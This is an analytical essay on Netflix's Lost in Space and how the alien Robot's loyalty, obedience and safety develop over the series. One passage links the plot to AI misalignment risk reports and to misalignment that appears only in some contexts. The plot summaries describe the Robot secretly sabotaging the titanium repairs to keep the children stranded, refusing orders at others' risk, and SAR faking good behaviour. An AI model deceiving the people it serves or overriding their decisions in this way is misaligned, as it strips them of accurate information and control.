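# Netflix's Lost in Space (2018–2021) and the loyalty of its alien Robot

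## The series and its alien Robot

*Lost in Space* is an American science fiction television series about a family of space colonists who lose their way, and about the alien robot that becomes their youngest child's companion. Netflix released it in three seasons: ten episodes on April 13, 2018, ten on December 24, 2019 and eight on December 1, 2021. It is a remake of the series that producer Irwin Allen made for CBS from 1965 to 1968. Allen took the premise from *The Swiss Family Robinson*, an 1812 novel about a shipwrecked family. A film version came out in 1998 and received poor reviews.

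The screenwriters Matt Sazama and Burk Sharpless developed the new version. When Netflix (2016) announced its order for a first season, it named Zack Estrin as showrunner, the producer in overall charge of the writing and filming. Kevin Burns, an executive producer who had wanted a remake for years, brought a list of things the writers had to keep to their first meeting. Burns recalled in Hidden Remote's *Talking Netflix’s Lost in Space with executive producers* (2018) that the family had to be called Robinson, and there had to be a Dr. Smith, a chariot (the family's ground vehicle) and a robot. The biggest discussion during development was about what sort of robot it should be.

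Sources disagree on whether the makers planned the story in three parts from the start. Estrin said they did in Netflix's *Lost in Space Renewed for Third & Final Season*. Sharpless said in Den of Geek's *Lost in Space Season 3* that the Robot's relationship to those who built it was always going to supply the three acts. But Drama Quarterly's *New danger, Will Robinson*, published the week of the premiere, described a series that could run for a decade. Emmet Asher-Perrin, reviewing the ending in Reactor's *Lost in Space Veers Wildly Off Course in Its Final Season* (2021), found the three-season plan hard to believe because the last season drops so many threads. Sharpless also said that the makers had some shots of the final episode in mind before they made the pilot, which suggests they knew where the Robot would end up, though perhaps not how many seasons that would take.

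### The Robinsons and their story

Maureen Robinson (Molly Parker) is an aerospace engineer and commands the family's ship. Her husband John (Toby Stephens), a former Navy SEAL, has spent much of his time away on duty in recent years, and their marriage is in trouble when the series begins. Judy (Taylor Russell), the eldest child, is a doctor at 18. Penny (Mina Sundwall), the middle child, thinks of herself as the ordinary one and takes to writing. Will (Maxwell Jenkins), the youngest, failed the qualifying test and is on the mission only because Maureen had the result falsified.

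The woman who calls herself Dr. Smith (Parker Posey) also has no right to be on the voyage. She is June Harris, a con artist who drugged her wealthy sister and took her place. When that identity began to fail, she stole the identity card of the real Dr. Zachary Smith. She is the only other person who gets the Robot to obey her. Don West (Ignacio Serricchio), a mechanic and part-time smuggler, is the last member of the main group.

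In 2046 the Robinsons leave a damaged Earth on the Resolute, a colony ship bound for Alpha Centauri. When a robot attacks, the colonists flee in the ship's smaller craft, the Jupiters, and the family crashes on an unknown planet. There Will saves a wrecked alien robot, the Robot, which becomes his protector but turns out to be the attacker. It obeys Dr. Smith for a while, then breaks with her to defend Will against SAR, the "Second Alien Robot", which later leads the other robots against the humans. In the second season the family learns that the Resolute runs on a stolen alien engine and that its officers tortured a captive robot, Scarecrow, into operating it. The robots come to take the engine back, and the Robot pilots 97 children away while the adults stay behind. In the third season Will finds that the robots' makers are extinct, and SAR reveals that the robots killed them. SAR stabs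 Will, who survives with a mechanical heart. SAR then attacks Alpha Centauri. When Will's new heart fails, the Robot sacrifices itself to keep him alive. SAR stabs the heart again, and the Robot's consciousness passes into SAR's body and takes it over, which ends the war. Most of the freed robots go their own way, and Will and the Robot leave to explore space.

### From ship's equipment to alien

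The robot in the 1965 series, whose full title was Environmental Control Robot, model B-9, was part of the expedition's equipment. Human engineers had built it and stocked it with knowledge, including how to fly the Jupiter 2, the mission's only ship in that version. It was strong and could fire electrical bolts from its claws, but it also sang, sulked and played the guitar. When it became dangerous, a human was responsible. *How Does Lost in Space Compare to the Original Series and Movie?* (Roffman, 2024) summarises the premise that a foreign power sends the original Dr. Smith to tamper with the robot and wreck the voyage. In one episode, Smith opens a hatch in its chest and takes out the programming tapes.

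No human in the new series has anything like those tapes. The Robot comes from an unknown place with unknown instructions, and the first thing the Robinsons learn for certain about its past is that it attacked their ship. Inverse's *'Lost In Space'* notes that both versions of Dr. Smith gain control of the robot, but the new one does so without reprogramming it. She has to manipulate it as she does people. The article also calls the Robot's killings aboard the Resolute "pretty much inexcusable" and says they make it harder to like than its predecessor, which would never have done such a thing.

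Burns was fond of the old machine and owned the original costume, but described it to Hidden Remote as the child of a gumball machine and a vacuum cleaner. An alien appealed to him because neither the characters nor the audience would know what it could do or where it came from, and the writers could give it a history. Sazama's reason had more to do with drama. He told Drama Quarterly that everyone remembers *Lost in Space* as a story about a boy and a robot, and that to tell that story again, the writers had to make the robot a character with "desires and fears". A ship's appliance can have those too, as B-9 arguably did, but its wishes rarely put its owners at risk, whereas an alien with its own past may want something that the Robinsons cannot or should not give it.

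The films the makers named as models all pair a child with a powerful or unearthly companion. Sharpless listed *The Black Stallion*, *E.T.* and *Terminator 2* when talking to Tim Surette in *Lost in Space Creators on the Best Character*. Estrin drew on *E.T.* and *The Iron Giant*. These films give different reasons for the child's safety. In *The Black Stallion*, a boy patiently wins over a wild horse after they are shipwrecked together. The Terminator protects its boy because people captured and reprogrammed it. The Iron Giant is a weapon from space that decides, with a boy's encouragement, not to be one, and E.T. was never dangerous. *Lost in Space* borrows from all of them, so it can keep viewers unsure which explanation applies to the Robot. Sazama told Surette that the Robot begins as something like "a dangerous killer or a wild animal" and changes when it connects with Will, but declined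 to say how deep the change went.

Sharpless described the starting point as a thirteen-year-old's wish for a friend and bodyguard who does whatever you want. The writers then asked what would happen if the friend had a "dark side" and the child had to answer for it. Sazama described the same idea more briefly in CinemaBlend's *The Two Filmmakers Who Inspired Lost In Space's TV Reboot*. He named Steven Spielberg, who directed *E.T.*, and James Cameron, who directed *Terminator 2*, as the show's "patron saints" for combining wonder and terror.

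The new series kept the old robot's catchphrase, "Danger, Will Robinson!" According to MeTV's *The Robot had two actors provide his voice on Lost in Space*, B-9 says it only once in the original run, in an episode of the third and last season.

### Making a nearly silent machine readable

The Robot has a smooth plate instead of a face and hardly speaks. Viewers still have to follow its moods, because much of the plot depends on whether it is about to protect or kill someone.

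Brian Steele plays the Robot most of the time, wearing a suit built by Spectral Motion, the creature-effects studio that suggested him for the role. Steele had played one of the aliens in *Predators* and, as Ryan Britt noted for Inverse, the body of a killer robot in *Terminator Salvation*. Mike Elizalde, who owns the studio, grew up with the 1965 series and worried that its audience would reject a design so different from its robot, B-9. Elizalde said in Den of Geek's *Lost in Space* that the aim was alien technology that people, above all Will, could still relate to. The design appealed to viewers more than planned, and many said online that they found the Robot attractive.

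Production designer Ross Dempster told Gizmodo Australia that he wanted "a machine, not a creature". The site's reporter also noticed a reference number on the suit's chest, which implies that somebody manufactured the Robot. According to GamesRadar's *The Iron Giant, a protector, a future hero, and a former killer*, the brief also included the words "ancient" and "gravitas". Dempster left gaps in the body so that the camera would often see straight through it. The Robot changes from a many-limbed shape to a two-legged one after its rescue, so the designers needed both.

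The Robot's face is a dark panel full of moving points of light, blue when the Robot is calm and red when it is hostile. Dempster meant the lights as a nod to B-9, which had lights flashing behind a glass dome. Estrin explained in CineMovie's *Netflix's 'Lost in Space' Robot Has A Soul, Says Producer* that much of the performance comes from the lights because the Robot says so little. The colours signal its mood bluntly, but the first season never explains them. Inverse complained about this, while Sazama told Surette that the mystery was deliberate.

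Conveying subtler feelings took more work. The suit had a working light panel, but the producers found it too inexpressive and had digital artists replace it. fxguide's *Lost in Space* describes how Image Engine, a Vancouver effects company, worked on the show for about 13 months and produced more than 266 shots, most of them of the Robot. The Robot has no eyes or mouth to animate, so the artists made the plates along its spine rise and settle like a dog's hackles. For the scene in which Will finds it dying in a tree, they studied an old man with a shaking hand. Steele could not walk in the heavy suit quite as the filmmakers wanted, so in several scenes the entire Robot is digital, with a more mechanical gait. In 2019 the Visual Effects Society gave four artists its award for an animated character in a television episode for their work on the humanoid Robot.

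Benjamin Cook, one of two supervising sound editors, personally edited the sound of all the Robot's movements to keep it consistent. He looked for noises that sounded heavy but not like an ordinary electric motor. In later seasons, when several robots share the screen, each has its own whir. Estrin told Den of Geek that the team also gave each robot a different face and bearing, so that viewers would not have to rely on color to tell them apart (Scarecrow is gold and SAR is brown).

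Accounts of the Robot's voice conflict. Den of Geek reported in 2021 that Maxwell Jenkins, who plays Will, also speaks the Robot's lines, and took this as another way in which the Robot models itself on the boy. Around the time of the premiere, the editor, Cook, said in Gilchrist's *‘Lost in Space’ Again…50 Years Later* that the voice was based on Bill Mumy's, and that Mumy had recorded "Danger, Will Robinson!" for it. Mumy had played Will in 1965, and he makes a cameo in the new series' first episode as the man whose identity Dr. Smith steals. In both accounts, an actor who has played Will speaks the warning. Perhaps the producers changed their minds or blended recordings.

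The producers also kept the Robot out of Jenkins's sight until the first day of shooting, so that the boy's reaction would be real. Estrin saw "wonder and fear and awe and love" in it, which is close to what the writers wanted the audience to feel.

### Reception

The series drew a large audience from its first season to its last. The ratings company Nielsen estimated that 6.3 million people watched the premiere within three days, and that nearly 1.2 million of them had already watched the tenth episode (Associated Press, 2018). TVLine's *Lost In Space Tops Nielsen Streaming Ranking With Release Of Final Season* (2021) reports that the show led Nielsen's American chart of streaming originals the week its final season was released, with 1.2 billion minutes viewed, about twice the runner-up's total. That figure covers all 28 episodes, so it includes people catching up on earlier seasons.

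Critics were lukewarm at first. Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 1* lists 67% of 73 reviews as favourable. Euan Ferguson of the Guardian found the season "tedious to the point of catalepsy", and Hugo Rifkind of The Times thought it too bland for most people over 12. But Brian Tallerico of RogerEbert.com enjoyed it and was glad to recognise a little of *The Iron Giant*. The second season rose to 85% on Rotten Tomatoes' *Lost in Space*, though from only 13 reviews.

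The third season's 100% score on Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 3* means much less than it seems to, because it is based on six reviews, one of which gave three stars out of five. Critics who disliked the show had probably stopped reviewing it by then, and the audience score on the same site barely changed between the first season (74%) and the last (77%). Longer reviews of the ending disagree sharply. Britt, in *Netflix’s most underrated sci-fi series is finally complete*, ranks the whole series among the most elegant and compelling in science fiction. Asher-Perrin, whose review is not one of the six, had found the second season "engaging and thoughtful" but compared the third to reaching the bottom of a sundae and getting a mouthful of Worcestershire sauce.

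## Winning the Robot's loyalty and judging whether it is safe

Will wins the Robot's loyalty more or less by accident. In the first episode, "Impact", Judy dives to the family's sunken ship and the water freezes around her. John and Will go to find magnesium to melt the ice, but Will falls into a chasm and lands near a forest, where he finds a crashed alien ship and the Robot in pieces. As fire spreads through the trees, he helps it put itself back together, and it gets him out alive. It then follows him back to the family and melts the ice before Judy's air runs out. The Robot has saved two of the three Robinson children within hours, and for a while the family knows little else about it.

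### First impressions

The two-legged body that the Robot adopts after its rescue makes it easier to like. GamesRadar's *Netflix's Lost in Space is all about family, survival, and making friends* described the new shape as an adaptation, "less terrifying and more human-shaped", but added that the family comes to depend on a machine it cannot trust. The body may be only the first thing the Robot copies. In the fourth episode, the children clap to make some flowers open, and it claps too. It also raises its arms in triumph because Will did so earlier. At night in a cave, Judy lies awake and is the only one to see the Robot study the red handprints the children have left on the wall, look at its own hands and add a print without being told to.

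The handprint is probably the season's best evidence that the Robot has wishes of its own. But on the same walk, according to TVmaze's *The Robinsons Were Here Recap*, it imitates a predator's roar to scare the animal off. It learns from whatever is around it, which is reassuring only as long as those influences are good.

The Robot also does what Will tells it. It drives in fence posts and shoves a boulder out of the way. When Will orders it to stay in the cave, it stays there, although it has just warned that he is in danger. At some point Will gives it a general order never to hurt anyone.

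In the second episode, the Robot touches the hull of its wrecked ship, and Will somehow sees that it attacked the Resolute. He keeps this to himself, but Judy finds out from Angela Goddard, an engineer whose husband died in the attack. When Judy goes to radio their parents, Will overloads the circuit to stop her. He argues that the Robot has changed and deserves a second chance. Judy asks what happens if it changes again, but she helps him hide it.

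*Lost in Space shows a long-running problem with stories about AI*, which The Verge published in April 2018, distinguishes the characters by how they see the Robot. Will calls it "him" from the start, while his mother, Maureen, sees a tool, his father, John, sees a threat and Dr. Smith sees a weapon. This is a fair description of the early episodes, though the characters' trust in the Robot doesn't match what they know about it. Will trusts it most, even though he has watched it attack the ship. John distrusts it before he hears about any attack, because nobody knows what it is. Maureen, who doesn't know about the attack either, has seen how useful the Robot can be. When she radios the children from a scavenging trip, she says she feels better knowing it is with them. Judy starts to tell her about the attack, then looks at Will and says it can wait.

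Dr. Smith has an advantage over all of them because she cares what the Robot can do, not whether it is good. She was under arrest on the Resolute when the Robot attacked, and escaped in the confusion. In the fourth episode she comes closer than anyone else does all season to testing whether the Robot is safe. She follows the children to the cave, waits until they leave and points a gun at the Robot. The Robot had made the gun on the family's 3D printer, and Dr. Smith had taken it from under Will's mattress, where he hid it. She tells the Robot she knows it will not hurt her, because Will has forbidden it to hurt anyone. The Robot only studies her.

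She is unhappy with the result because a weapon that cannot hurt anyone is no use to her. She tells the Robot she needs it to have all its options available. She also predicts that people will turn on it, even Will, and promises to save it when he does.

### From "Transmission" to "Eulogy"

The order lasts one more episode. In "Transmission", the colonists build a tower of lights to signal the Resolute. Will's sisters want to bring the Robot back to help, so that everyone can see how useful it is, but Will prefers to wait until John is in a good mood. Dr. Smith, who expects to be arrested if the Resolute finds them, tells John that the children have hidden the Robot. When John confronts Will, Will says he promised to protect the Robot, and John replies that a child cannot make such a promise.

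The tower's light draws insects, which draw large reptile-like predators. Dr. Smith has switched off the fence, and the animals get into the camp. She urges Will to call the Robot, which arrives in time to knock one of them away from John. Then two animals attack the Robot, and it does nothing. According to TVmaze's *Transmission Recap*, Will realises that the Robot is obeying his order not to harm anyone. Dr. Smith tells him the order was a mistake, and he runs out and tells the Robot to be like it was before.

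That order is badly worded, because Will wants the Robot to defend itself but "before" also covers its attack on the Resolute. The Robot returns to its many-limbed form, throws the animals aside and turns its weapons on the colonists, who now recognise it. Will runs up to it and it powers down. He takes its hand as it becomes humanoid again, while Dr. Smith watches and smiles.

The first order also fails, though less seriously. Will presumably meant "anyone" to cover people, but the Robot applies it to animals that are tearing at it. It had just struck one of those animals to save John. Perhaps it ranks protecting the family above the order, or perhaps it does not count a shove as harm. Will is supposed to be in control, but he cannot tell which. The writers may also just have wanted an entrance for the Robot.

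In the next episode, "Eulogy", the colonists argue over what to do with the Robot. Angela describes how it killed her husband in front of her. Victor Dhar, the colonists' rather pompous representative, wants to treat it as a criminal. John, who has changed his mind about the Robot, answers that it is a machine and not a man, that it has changed, and that it kept his family safe when he could not. Another colonist, Peter Beckert, repeats Judy's question about what happens if it changes again. John says that Will controls it.

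They let the Robot stay on conditions. Will must keep it away from other people, keep track of where it is at all times and report any change in it. He also gets a list of chores for it to do. These are sensible rules for a dangerous animal or heavy equipment, but they all depend on a boy of about eleven to enforce them.

John seems to see this. He takes Will and the Robot on a hike, which goes well at first. The Robot breaks open a dull-looking rock to show Will the crystals inside, and they high-five. At the edge of a cliff, John asks Will to fetch a large stone without the Robot's help, then tells him they need 26 more, one for each person who died on the Resolute. Will protests that the Robot is his friend, and John reminds him that it wasn't always. John names Angela's husband as he lays a stone. He helps Will lift the last one and says they must hope never to add another.

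Meanwhile Dr. Smith, who is posing as a therapist, gets Angela to relive the killing in as much detail as possible. Smith remarks that the colonists are welcoming the Robot and that nobody can do anything about it. By then Angela has found the gun hanging in a bag in the forest. That evening the family is playing cards, and Smith suggests that Will fetch his mother. While he is out, Angela walks in and draws the gun on the Robot.

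The Robot had let Dr. Smith point the same gun at it in the cave, but this time it turns red. This is most likely because Will has told it to be as it was before and never clearly restored the old order, though it may also be able to tell a bluff from a threat. Angela shoots it without effect. John steps in, and the Robot throws him aside, injuring him. Will runs back and tells it to stop, and it does, just in time.

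Den of Geek's *Lost in Space Episode 6 Review* describes Dr. Smith's scheme as a demonstration of what happens when Will leaves the room, after John had promised the colonists that they were safe because Will had control. That seems right, but it does not make John's promise false, because Will does control the Robot. It holds back in the cave because he told it to, it menaces the colonists after he tells it to fight, and it stops both times he intervenes. Its obedience is therefore not simply a point in its favour. To predict what the Robot will do, the colonists now have to predict what Will is going to say and whether he will be there to say it.

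Will reaches a harsher conclusion and, while John recovers, leads the Robot back to the cliff. He tells it that it is the best friend he has ever had and that he is responsible for it, and hugs it. He then tells it to step off, and after looking at him for a moment, it does. Will adds a stone to the cairn.

Like AI companies today, the colonists must decide how much trust past good behaviour justifies. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that its AI models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk is low, but mainly because the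 models' abilities are still limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". John cannot take comfort in the Robot's abilities being limited, since it has already killed 27 people. Anthropic also concedes that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected. A robot that is gentle beside Will and violent when he leaves the room is a crude example. The comparison is limited because, unlike the Robinsons, a developer can run thousands of tests on a model and retrain it.

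### Dr. Smith takes command

The fall breaks the Robot apart without destroying it. Dr. Smith finds the pieces and cannot get them to reassemble, but she discovers an alien signal that stirs them. In the ninth episode, "Resurrection", she drives Maureen, her prisoner, to the wreck of the alien ship and offers to help get the children off the planet if Maureen helps her there. According to TVmaze's *Resurrection Recap*, neither woman can work the controls. Judy tracks them down and overpowers Dr. Smith, but the Robot revives and now obeys Dr. Smith.

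It is less clear why the Robot becomes loyal to Dr. Smith. Her speech in the cave suggests one reason. She said that Will would turn on the Robot and that she would save it, and both things have happened, the first largely because she arranged it. If the Robot understood and remembered her, it may feel that it owes her something. A simpler possibility is that it attaches itself to whoever puts it back together. That would also explain its devotion to Will. He would have won it over by being the first to find it, and his kindness would have mattered only because it made him stop to help.

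The same episode reveals that the Robot attacked the Resolute to recover a stolen engine. The killings therefore had a purpose, but the revelation comes too late to affect how anyone handles the Robot, and it hardly makes the Robot safer while the engine is still missing.

In the finale, "Danger, Will Robinson", Dr. Smith takes over the Jupiter 2 with the Robot as her bodyguard. She assures Will that he and the Robot can still be friends. He answers that "it" is not his friend, and Penny points out that he did not say "he". Den of Geek's *Lost in Space Episode 10 Review* criticises Penny's line because viewers could have noticed the pronoun themselves. In the fourth episode, Judy, the sceptic, accidentally called the Robot "he" and then insisted that it was just a pronoun.

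Maureen handles the Robot better than anyone because she doesn't expect friendship from it. She has worked out that it will protect its current master, Dr. Smith, whatever else is going on, so she sends the ship into a dive towards the planet. The Robot detects the danger to Dr. Smith and hurries her to the most secure part of the ship, where Maureen locks them both in.

They break out, and the Robot corners the family in the cargo bay. Will walks up to it and tries to revive their friendship, but the Robot raises a fist to crush him. Maureen knocks it aside with a mechanical arm and ejects it into space, but it returns with SAR, which has come for the engine. When SAR is about to kill Will, the Robot's face changes from red to blue. It attacks SAR, and both hurtle out of the ship.

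### A choice or an old bond

Surette asked the developers whether the Robot had made a conscious choice, given that it was still linked to Dr. Smith. They leaned towards yes but did not rule out the alternative. Sharpless called the matter partly a mystery. He said the writers wanted viewers to ask whether the Robot could make "an actual choice" between its original programming and its friendship with the boy, and he hoped viewers would feel it had taken a "first step into a larger world". Sazama was more guarded and left open, for season one, how deeply the Robot had changed.

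The events fit both explanations, that the Robot's bond with Will reasserts itself and that the Robot chooses to save him. The Robot responds to mortal danger to Will, as it did in the forest fire. When Will appealed to their friendship a few minutes earlier, it raised its fist at him, so the rescue looks more like a triggered response than a change of heart. But nobody orders the Robot to save Will, and it has to fight one of its own kind to do so, which supports choice. An automatic bond should also have stopped it from raising its fist at him. Someone who believes in the bond can reply that Dr. Smith's claim on the Robot took priority until Maureen threw it off the ship and away from Smith.

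The two explanations can both be true. Sharpless, speaking for the Robot, described the boy as someone "I've become so attached to". A man who runs into a burning house for his brother acts out of attachment and still decides to go. A case in which the Robot refuses an order from the person it is attached to would help more, but the first season has no clear example, and the Robot even steps off a cliff because Will asks it to.

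Critics described the first change in other words, which imply different explanations. The Verge wrote that the Robot seems to "imprint" on Will, as a duckling does on the first thing it sees. Abigail Nussbaum, in her review for Strange Horizons, wrote that it "reprograms itself to be loyal to him". Her wording implies that the Robot already controlled its own loyalties in the first episode, so the finale can be explained without any new freedom. But then the Robot could presumably reprogram itself again, which Judy feared.

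The Verge's main complaint is that the writers drop what most interested its critic, the signs of the Robot's developing mind and how the family's attitudes would change along with it. The Robot goes off the cliff and disappears from the story, and by the time it returns there is room only for the question "Is it a bad robot, or isn't it?" The critic finds that *The Iron Giant* handles a similar friendship more gracefully. SAR adds to the problem, because if Will's robot can learn and change, it is strange to bring in another that is "plain evil". Later seasons partly answer that objection by giving SAR a reason for what it does, but a viewer in April 2018 could not have known that.

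Sharpless said the season was about the question "is it good or is it bad?", which is almost the question The Verge found too small. The writers were deliberately aiming at something narrower than the critic wanted. The complaint still has merit, because "Eulogy" had already gone further. After that episode, it makes little sense to ask whether the Robot is good without also asking who is giving the orders. Dr. Smith's takeover follows from this, and Maureen's dive uses it cleverly. The last fight settles the matter by having the Robot turn blue at the right moment.

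Nussbaum calls the friendship probably the season's least interesting storyline, because the Robot will obviously go bad again and then remember its old friend at the last minute. Den of Geek's reviewer also thought the ending inevitable but did not mind, and judged the Robot's story the cleanest and most satisfying of any character's in the season. Nussbaum admits that she may be the wrong age for a story about a boy and his monster, but she likes how it lets Will work through his anxiety, his anger at John for leaving and his sense that he has not earned his place on the mission. The cairn-building scene supports her view, since it is one of the strongest scenes with the Robot even though the Robot has nothing to do for most of it.

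## Forcing a robot to work, and living with one that refuses

The Resolute depended on an alien robot before the Robinsons did. Early in the second season, the Robinsons return to the ship after seven months on an ocean planet and find it almost deserted, with a damaged robot crawling through its halls. John and Maureen trap it in the engine room. Ben Adler, head of the ship's Advanced Technology unit, arrives from the planet below and explains that this is Scarecrow, who has piloted the Resolute on every voyage.

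### The engine and its pilot

The Christmas Star was an alien ship with Scarecrow on board, though people on Earth believe it was a meteor that made their planet unlivable. In TVmaze's *Scarecrow Recap*, Alistair Hastings, the intelligence officer who secretly runs the project, says his engineers could not copy the ship's engine and so built the Resolute around it. They still needed Scarecrow, because only a robot can operate an alien engine. The Resolute made 23 trips to Alpha Centauri and back, according to the Lost in Space Wiki. On the 24th, the Robot attacked the ship to recover the engine.

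In their defense, the humans might say that they salvaged the engine from a ship that had just wrecked their world. One theory on the wiki is that Scarecrow came to wipe them out, since the third season reveals that a robot had worked out Earth's location by scanning a sleeping astronaut. If so, the humans had good reason to lock Scarecrow up, but not to put it to work.

Adler says he found a rudimentary way to communicate with the robot Scarecrow. His technicians give it electric shocks until it responds. He tells Will that it feels no pain, and Will answers that this is like talking to someone by hitting them with a stick. Adler thinks the boy is personifying a machine. But Adler himself named the robot after the character in *The Wizard of Oz*, because the metal filaments hanging from it looked like glowing straw. The technicians use the name mockingly by the time Will meets the robot,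 according to Show Snob's *Lost in Space season 2, episode 4 recap* (2020).

Adler wants to see his wife and sons again, and he doesn't mind whether the ship's pilot is willing or captive. Hastings wants the ship to reach Alpha Centauri regardless of the consequences, and he distrusts a willing pilot. When Adler later reports that the Robot cares about other living things, Hastings replies that this makes it more dangerous. He has a point, because a pilot that cares about others may refuse, for their sake, to fly.

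Forcing Scarecrow to work gets the Resolute through 23 voyages, but it leaves the ship with a pilot that hates its crew. Scarecrow has scarred Adler's chest, and it gets loose when the Robot and SAR fight on board after the first season, while the colonists flee to a desert planet. The officers also have to hide how the ship works. Captain Kamal clears the bridge when they pick up signals from many alien ships closing in, and Hastings has John confined after John finds the recording. Hastings and Kamal then plan to leave with only the people already on board, stranding about 500 colonists. The ship is short of clean water, and Kamal promises to send a relief crew, but the stranded colonists cannot object because they don't know about the plan.

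The approaching robots want their engine back. Hastings's answer to all this is to capture a second robot.

### Will tries kindness

Will thinks he can do better. He talks Adler into switching off the containment field without asking Maureen, introduces himself to Scarecrow and gives it an arm from SAR to replace its missing one. Scarecrow attaches the arm and touches a scar that the Robot once left on Will's arm. Will then takes out a model of the Robot, explains that the Robot is his friend and says he hopes Scarecrow can be one too. Scarecrow smashes the model and lunges at Will but stops just short.

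This counts against the idea that a robot attaches itself to whoever repairs it. Bringing Scarecrow an arm is a smaller act than helping the Robot in the burning forest, but Scarecrow's past treatment probably matters more. Will arrives with Adler, who is responsible for the shocks and needs Scarecrow back at work. Adler later tells Maureen that Will was never in danger, though it is unclear how he could know that.

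Will does better on his next visit, when he asks for nothing. He tells Scarecrow, now caged in the engine room, that it doesn't belong in a box. Scarecrow reaches a claw through the bars and points to a damaged part of the engine housing, where Will finds the Robot's claw print. When he touches the print, he sees through the Robot's eyes and learns that the Robot is alive on the planet below.

### SAR poses as the Robot

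Will goes down to look for the Robot with Maureen and Adler. In "Severed", predators get past their camp's failing security perimeter, and a robot appears and scares them off. Will hugs it. It leads the group to a cave covered in drawings, which Show Snob describes as Will's memories, and keeps pointing at a drawing of the forest fire where Will and the Robot met. According to *Lost in Space Recap* (Hart, 2019), Will then has a vision that shows him this is not his Robot. He suggests to his mother that they leave and come back for it later. The robot, SAR, then stops pretending to be Will's Robot and attacks him.

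The disguise works because SAR repeats what first won the family over. It rescues them from danger, and it seems to remember what Will remembers. Maureen, an engineer who has lived with the Robot, notices nothing wrong. Only the mental link between Will and the Robot gives SAR away, so anyone relying on its good behaviour alone would have been fooled.

Adler crushes SAR with a device that Maureen had thought was only for controlling robots. He tells her they could not risk losing Will, but he also needs the boy to bring in the Robot. SAR had trapped the Robot and used it as bait, for reasons the show doesn't reveal until the third season. Will falls into a fissure and finds the real Robot there.

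### The Robot says no

On the way back to the transport, Will shows the Robot how to handle a horse named Gypsy. The Robot asks whether the horse is a friend even though Will puts a bit in its mouth, and Will promises that the bit doesn't hurt. Later the Robot pulls the bit out, and Will, not noticing how much he sounds like Adler, explains that the horse needs it because she doesn't know better and would wander off.

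In TVmaze's *Evolution Recap*, the Robot then shields Gypsy from a stampede, but the horse dies of poisoning. The Robot fetches a stone as a memorial, much as Will did for the people it had killed. Guards are waiting in the transport with an electrified container, but Adler calls off the capture when he sees the Robot still holding the horse's bit.

Back on the Resolute, Penny tells Will that the Robot has changed, because they now follow it when it used to follow them. Will expects it to go back to normal. Then Hastings, trying to stop Maureen's mutiny, opens an airlock and traps Don and the head mechanic, Ava, in a compartment filling with gas. The Robot warns of danger to a "friend" and goes with Will and Penny to the compartment, but it ignores Will's pleas and keeps walking. It finds Hastings's men shocking Scarecrow, knocks them aside and opens the cage, but Scarecrow is dying. In TVmaze's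 *Unknown Recap*, Will apologises for what people have done to Scarecrow, then says they need the Robot to get home. The Robot says "No" and carries Scarecrow away.

This is the first time the Robot clearly refuses Will. It has decided that Scarecrow needs it more than Will does. Nobody else has taken command of it, as Dr. Smith once did, and it isn't simply siding with its own kind, because it fought SAR to save Will.

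Don and Ava nearly die because of that decision. Maureen saves them by using a maintenance pod to seal the airlock from outside, but the Robot could not have known that she would. One could defend the decision by arguing that the mechanics had a whole crew to help them and Scarecrow had nobody, though nothing suggests that the Robot reasoned this way.

The Robot's refusal to fly the Resolute is easier to defend. The refusal delays everyone's journey, but the Robot explains itself as well as it can and asks Will for help. It shows him that the symbols on Scarecrow's arm resemble those on a huge metal ring on the planet, where Scarecrow might recover. Will agrees to help because the Robot has always helped his family, and he promises Adler that they will return before the ship has to leave. When guards catch them boarding the Jupiter 2, the Robot says it must help its "family" and begs Adler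 by name. Adler, who a moment earlier had chosen his own family over Will's friend, helps get Scarecrow aboard and leaves with Will.

This time the Robot suffers most. It holds off the guards until the ship has left, and Hastings's men then cage it, fasten it to the engine mount and, according to TVmaze's *Shell Game Recap*, drill a hole in it for a connector. Show Snob pointed out that this treatment might make the Robot unwilling to fly for Hastings. When shocked, it mutters Will's name, which surprises Hastings, and even Dr. Smith worries that Hastings is breaking it. John, Maureen and Don free it before anyone learns whether force would have worked.

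Afterwards the Robot helps the Robinsons again, but it no longer does whatever they ask. When Maureen wants to go to Alpha Centauri, it answers "danger", because the other robots could follow them to the colony. Dr. Smith gets it alone in the ship meant for the children and tries to leave with it. It used to obey her, but now it refuses and stares at her. She walks out and lets the children board.

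Roffman's *Everything that Happened in 'Lost in Space' Season 2* (2021) credits the Robot with "limited free will" but says it never hesitates to help Will when he is directly in danger. Emmet Asher-Perrin's *Lost in Space Continues to Evolve in Season 2* (Reactor, 2019) focuses on Will learning that you cannot control someone and still call them a friend. Asher-Perrin also sees a question about consent, since the robots cannot easily say what they want. Will's disagreement with the Robot over the horse Gypsy supports that reading, because Will is sure he knows what Gypsy needs. Sharpless later told Den of Geek that the story was never about the Robot becoming Will's servant. But the writers had started from a boy's wish for an obedient bodyguard, so Will has to give up the obedience that made the friendship attractive.

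### The missing titanium

Before the children leave the Resolute, Will asks the Robot to look out for the others as it looks out for him. In the third season, almost a year later, the children are stranded on a planet under constant meteor strikes. They need titanium to repair their Jupiter's engine before debris from colliding asteroids makes it too dangerous to launch. But the Robot has been secretly throwing away the titanium they collect, because the other robots are hunting Will and it believes he is safer if nobody leaves.

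Here the Robot is loyal to Will alone, and the other children suffer for it. Will suffers too, because he wants to get the children to safety and then go back for his parents with the Robot's help. When the Robot said "No" on the Resolute, Will could at least argue, and he eventually joined in, but this time he can't argue because he doesn't know the Robot is refusing.

The plan uncomfortably resembles Hastings's. He was willing to strand about 500 people to protect the ship, and he hid this from them. The Robot keeps 97 children stranded to protect one of them and hides that too. Its motive is more sympathetic and it tortures nobody, but that may not comfort the children waiting under the meteors. Asher-Perrin's lesson still holds, since caging the Robot would still be wrong. But the children also need to know when the Robot is working against them, and its affection for Will doesn't help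 them find out.

### Scarecrow's end and Adler's remorse

On the desert planet, Adler locks Will in the cockpit to keep him safe and takes Scarecrow out to the ring as a lightning storm arrives early. He tells Scarecrow that next time they should do things differently from the start. The lightning kills him and restores Scarecrow, but it also wakes dozens of other robots, which join the pursuit of the engine. Adler's one generous act makes the attack worse but does not cause it, since alien ships were already on their way.

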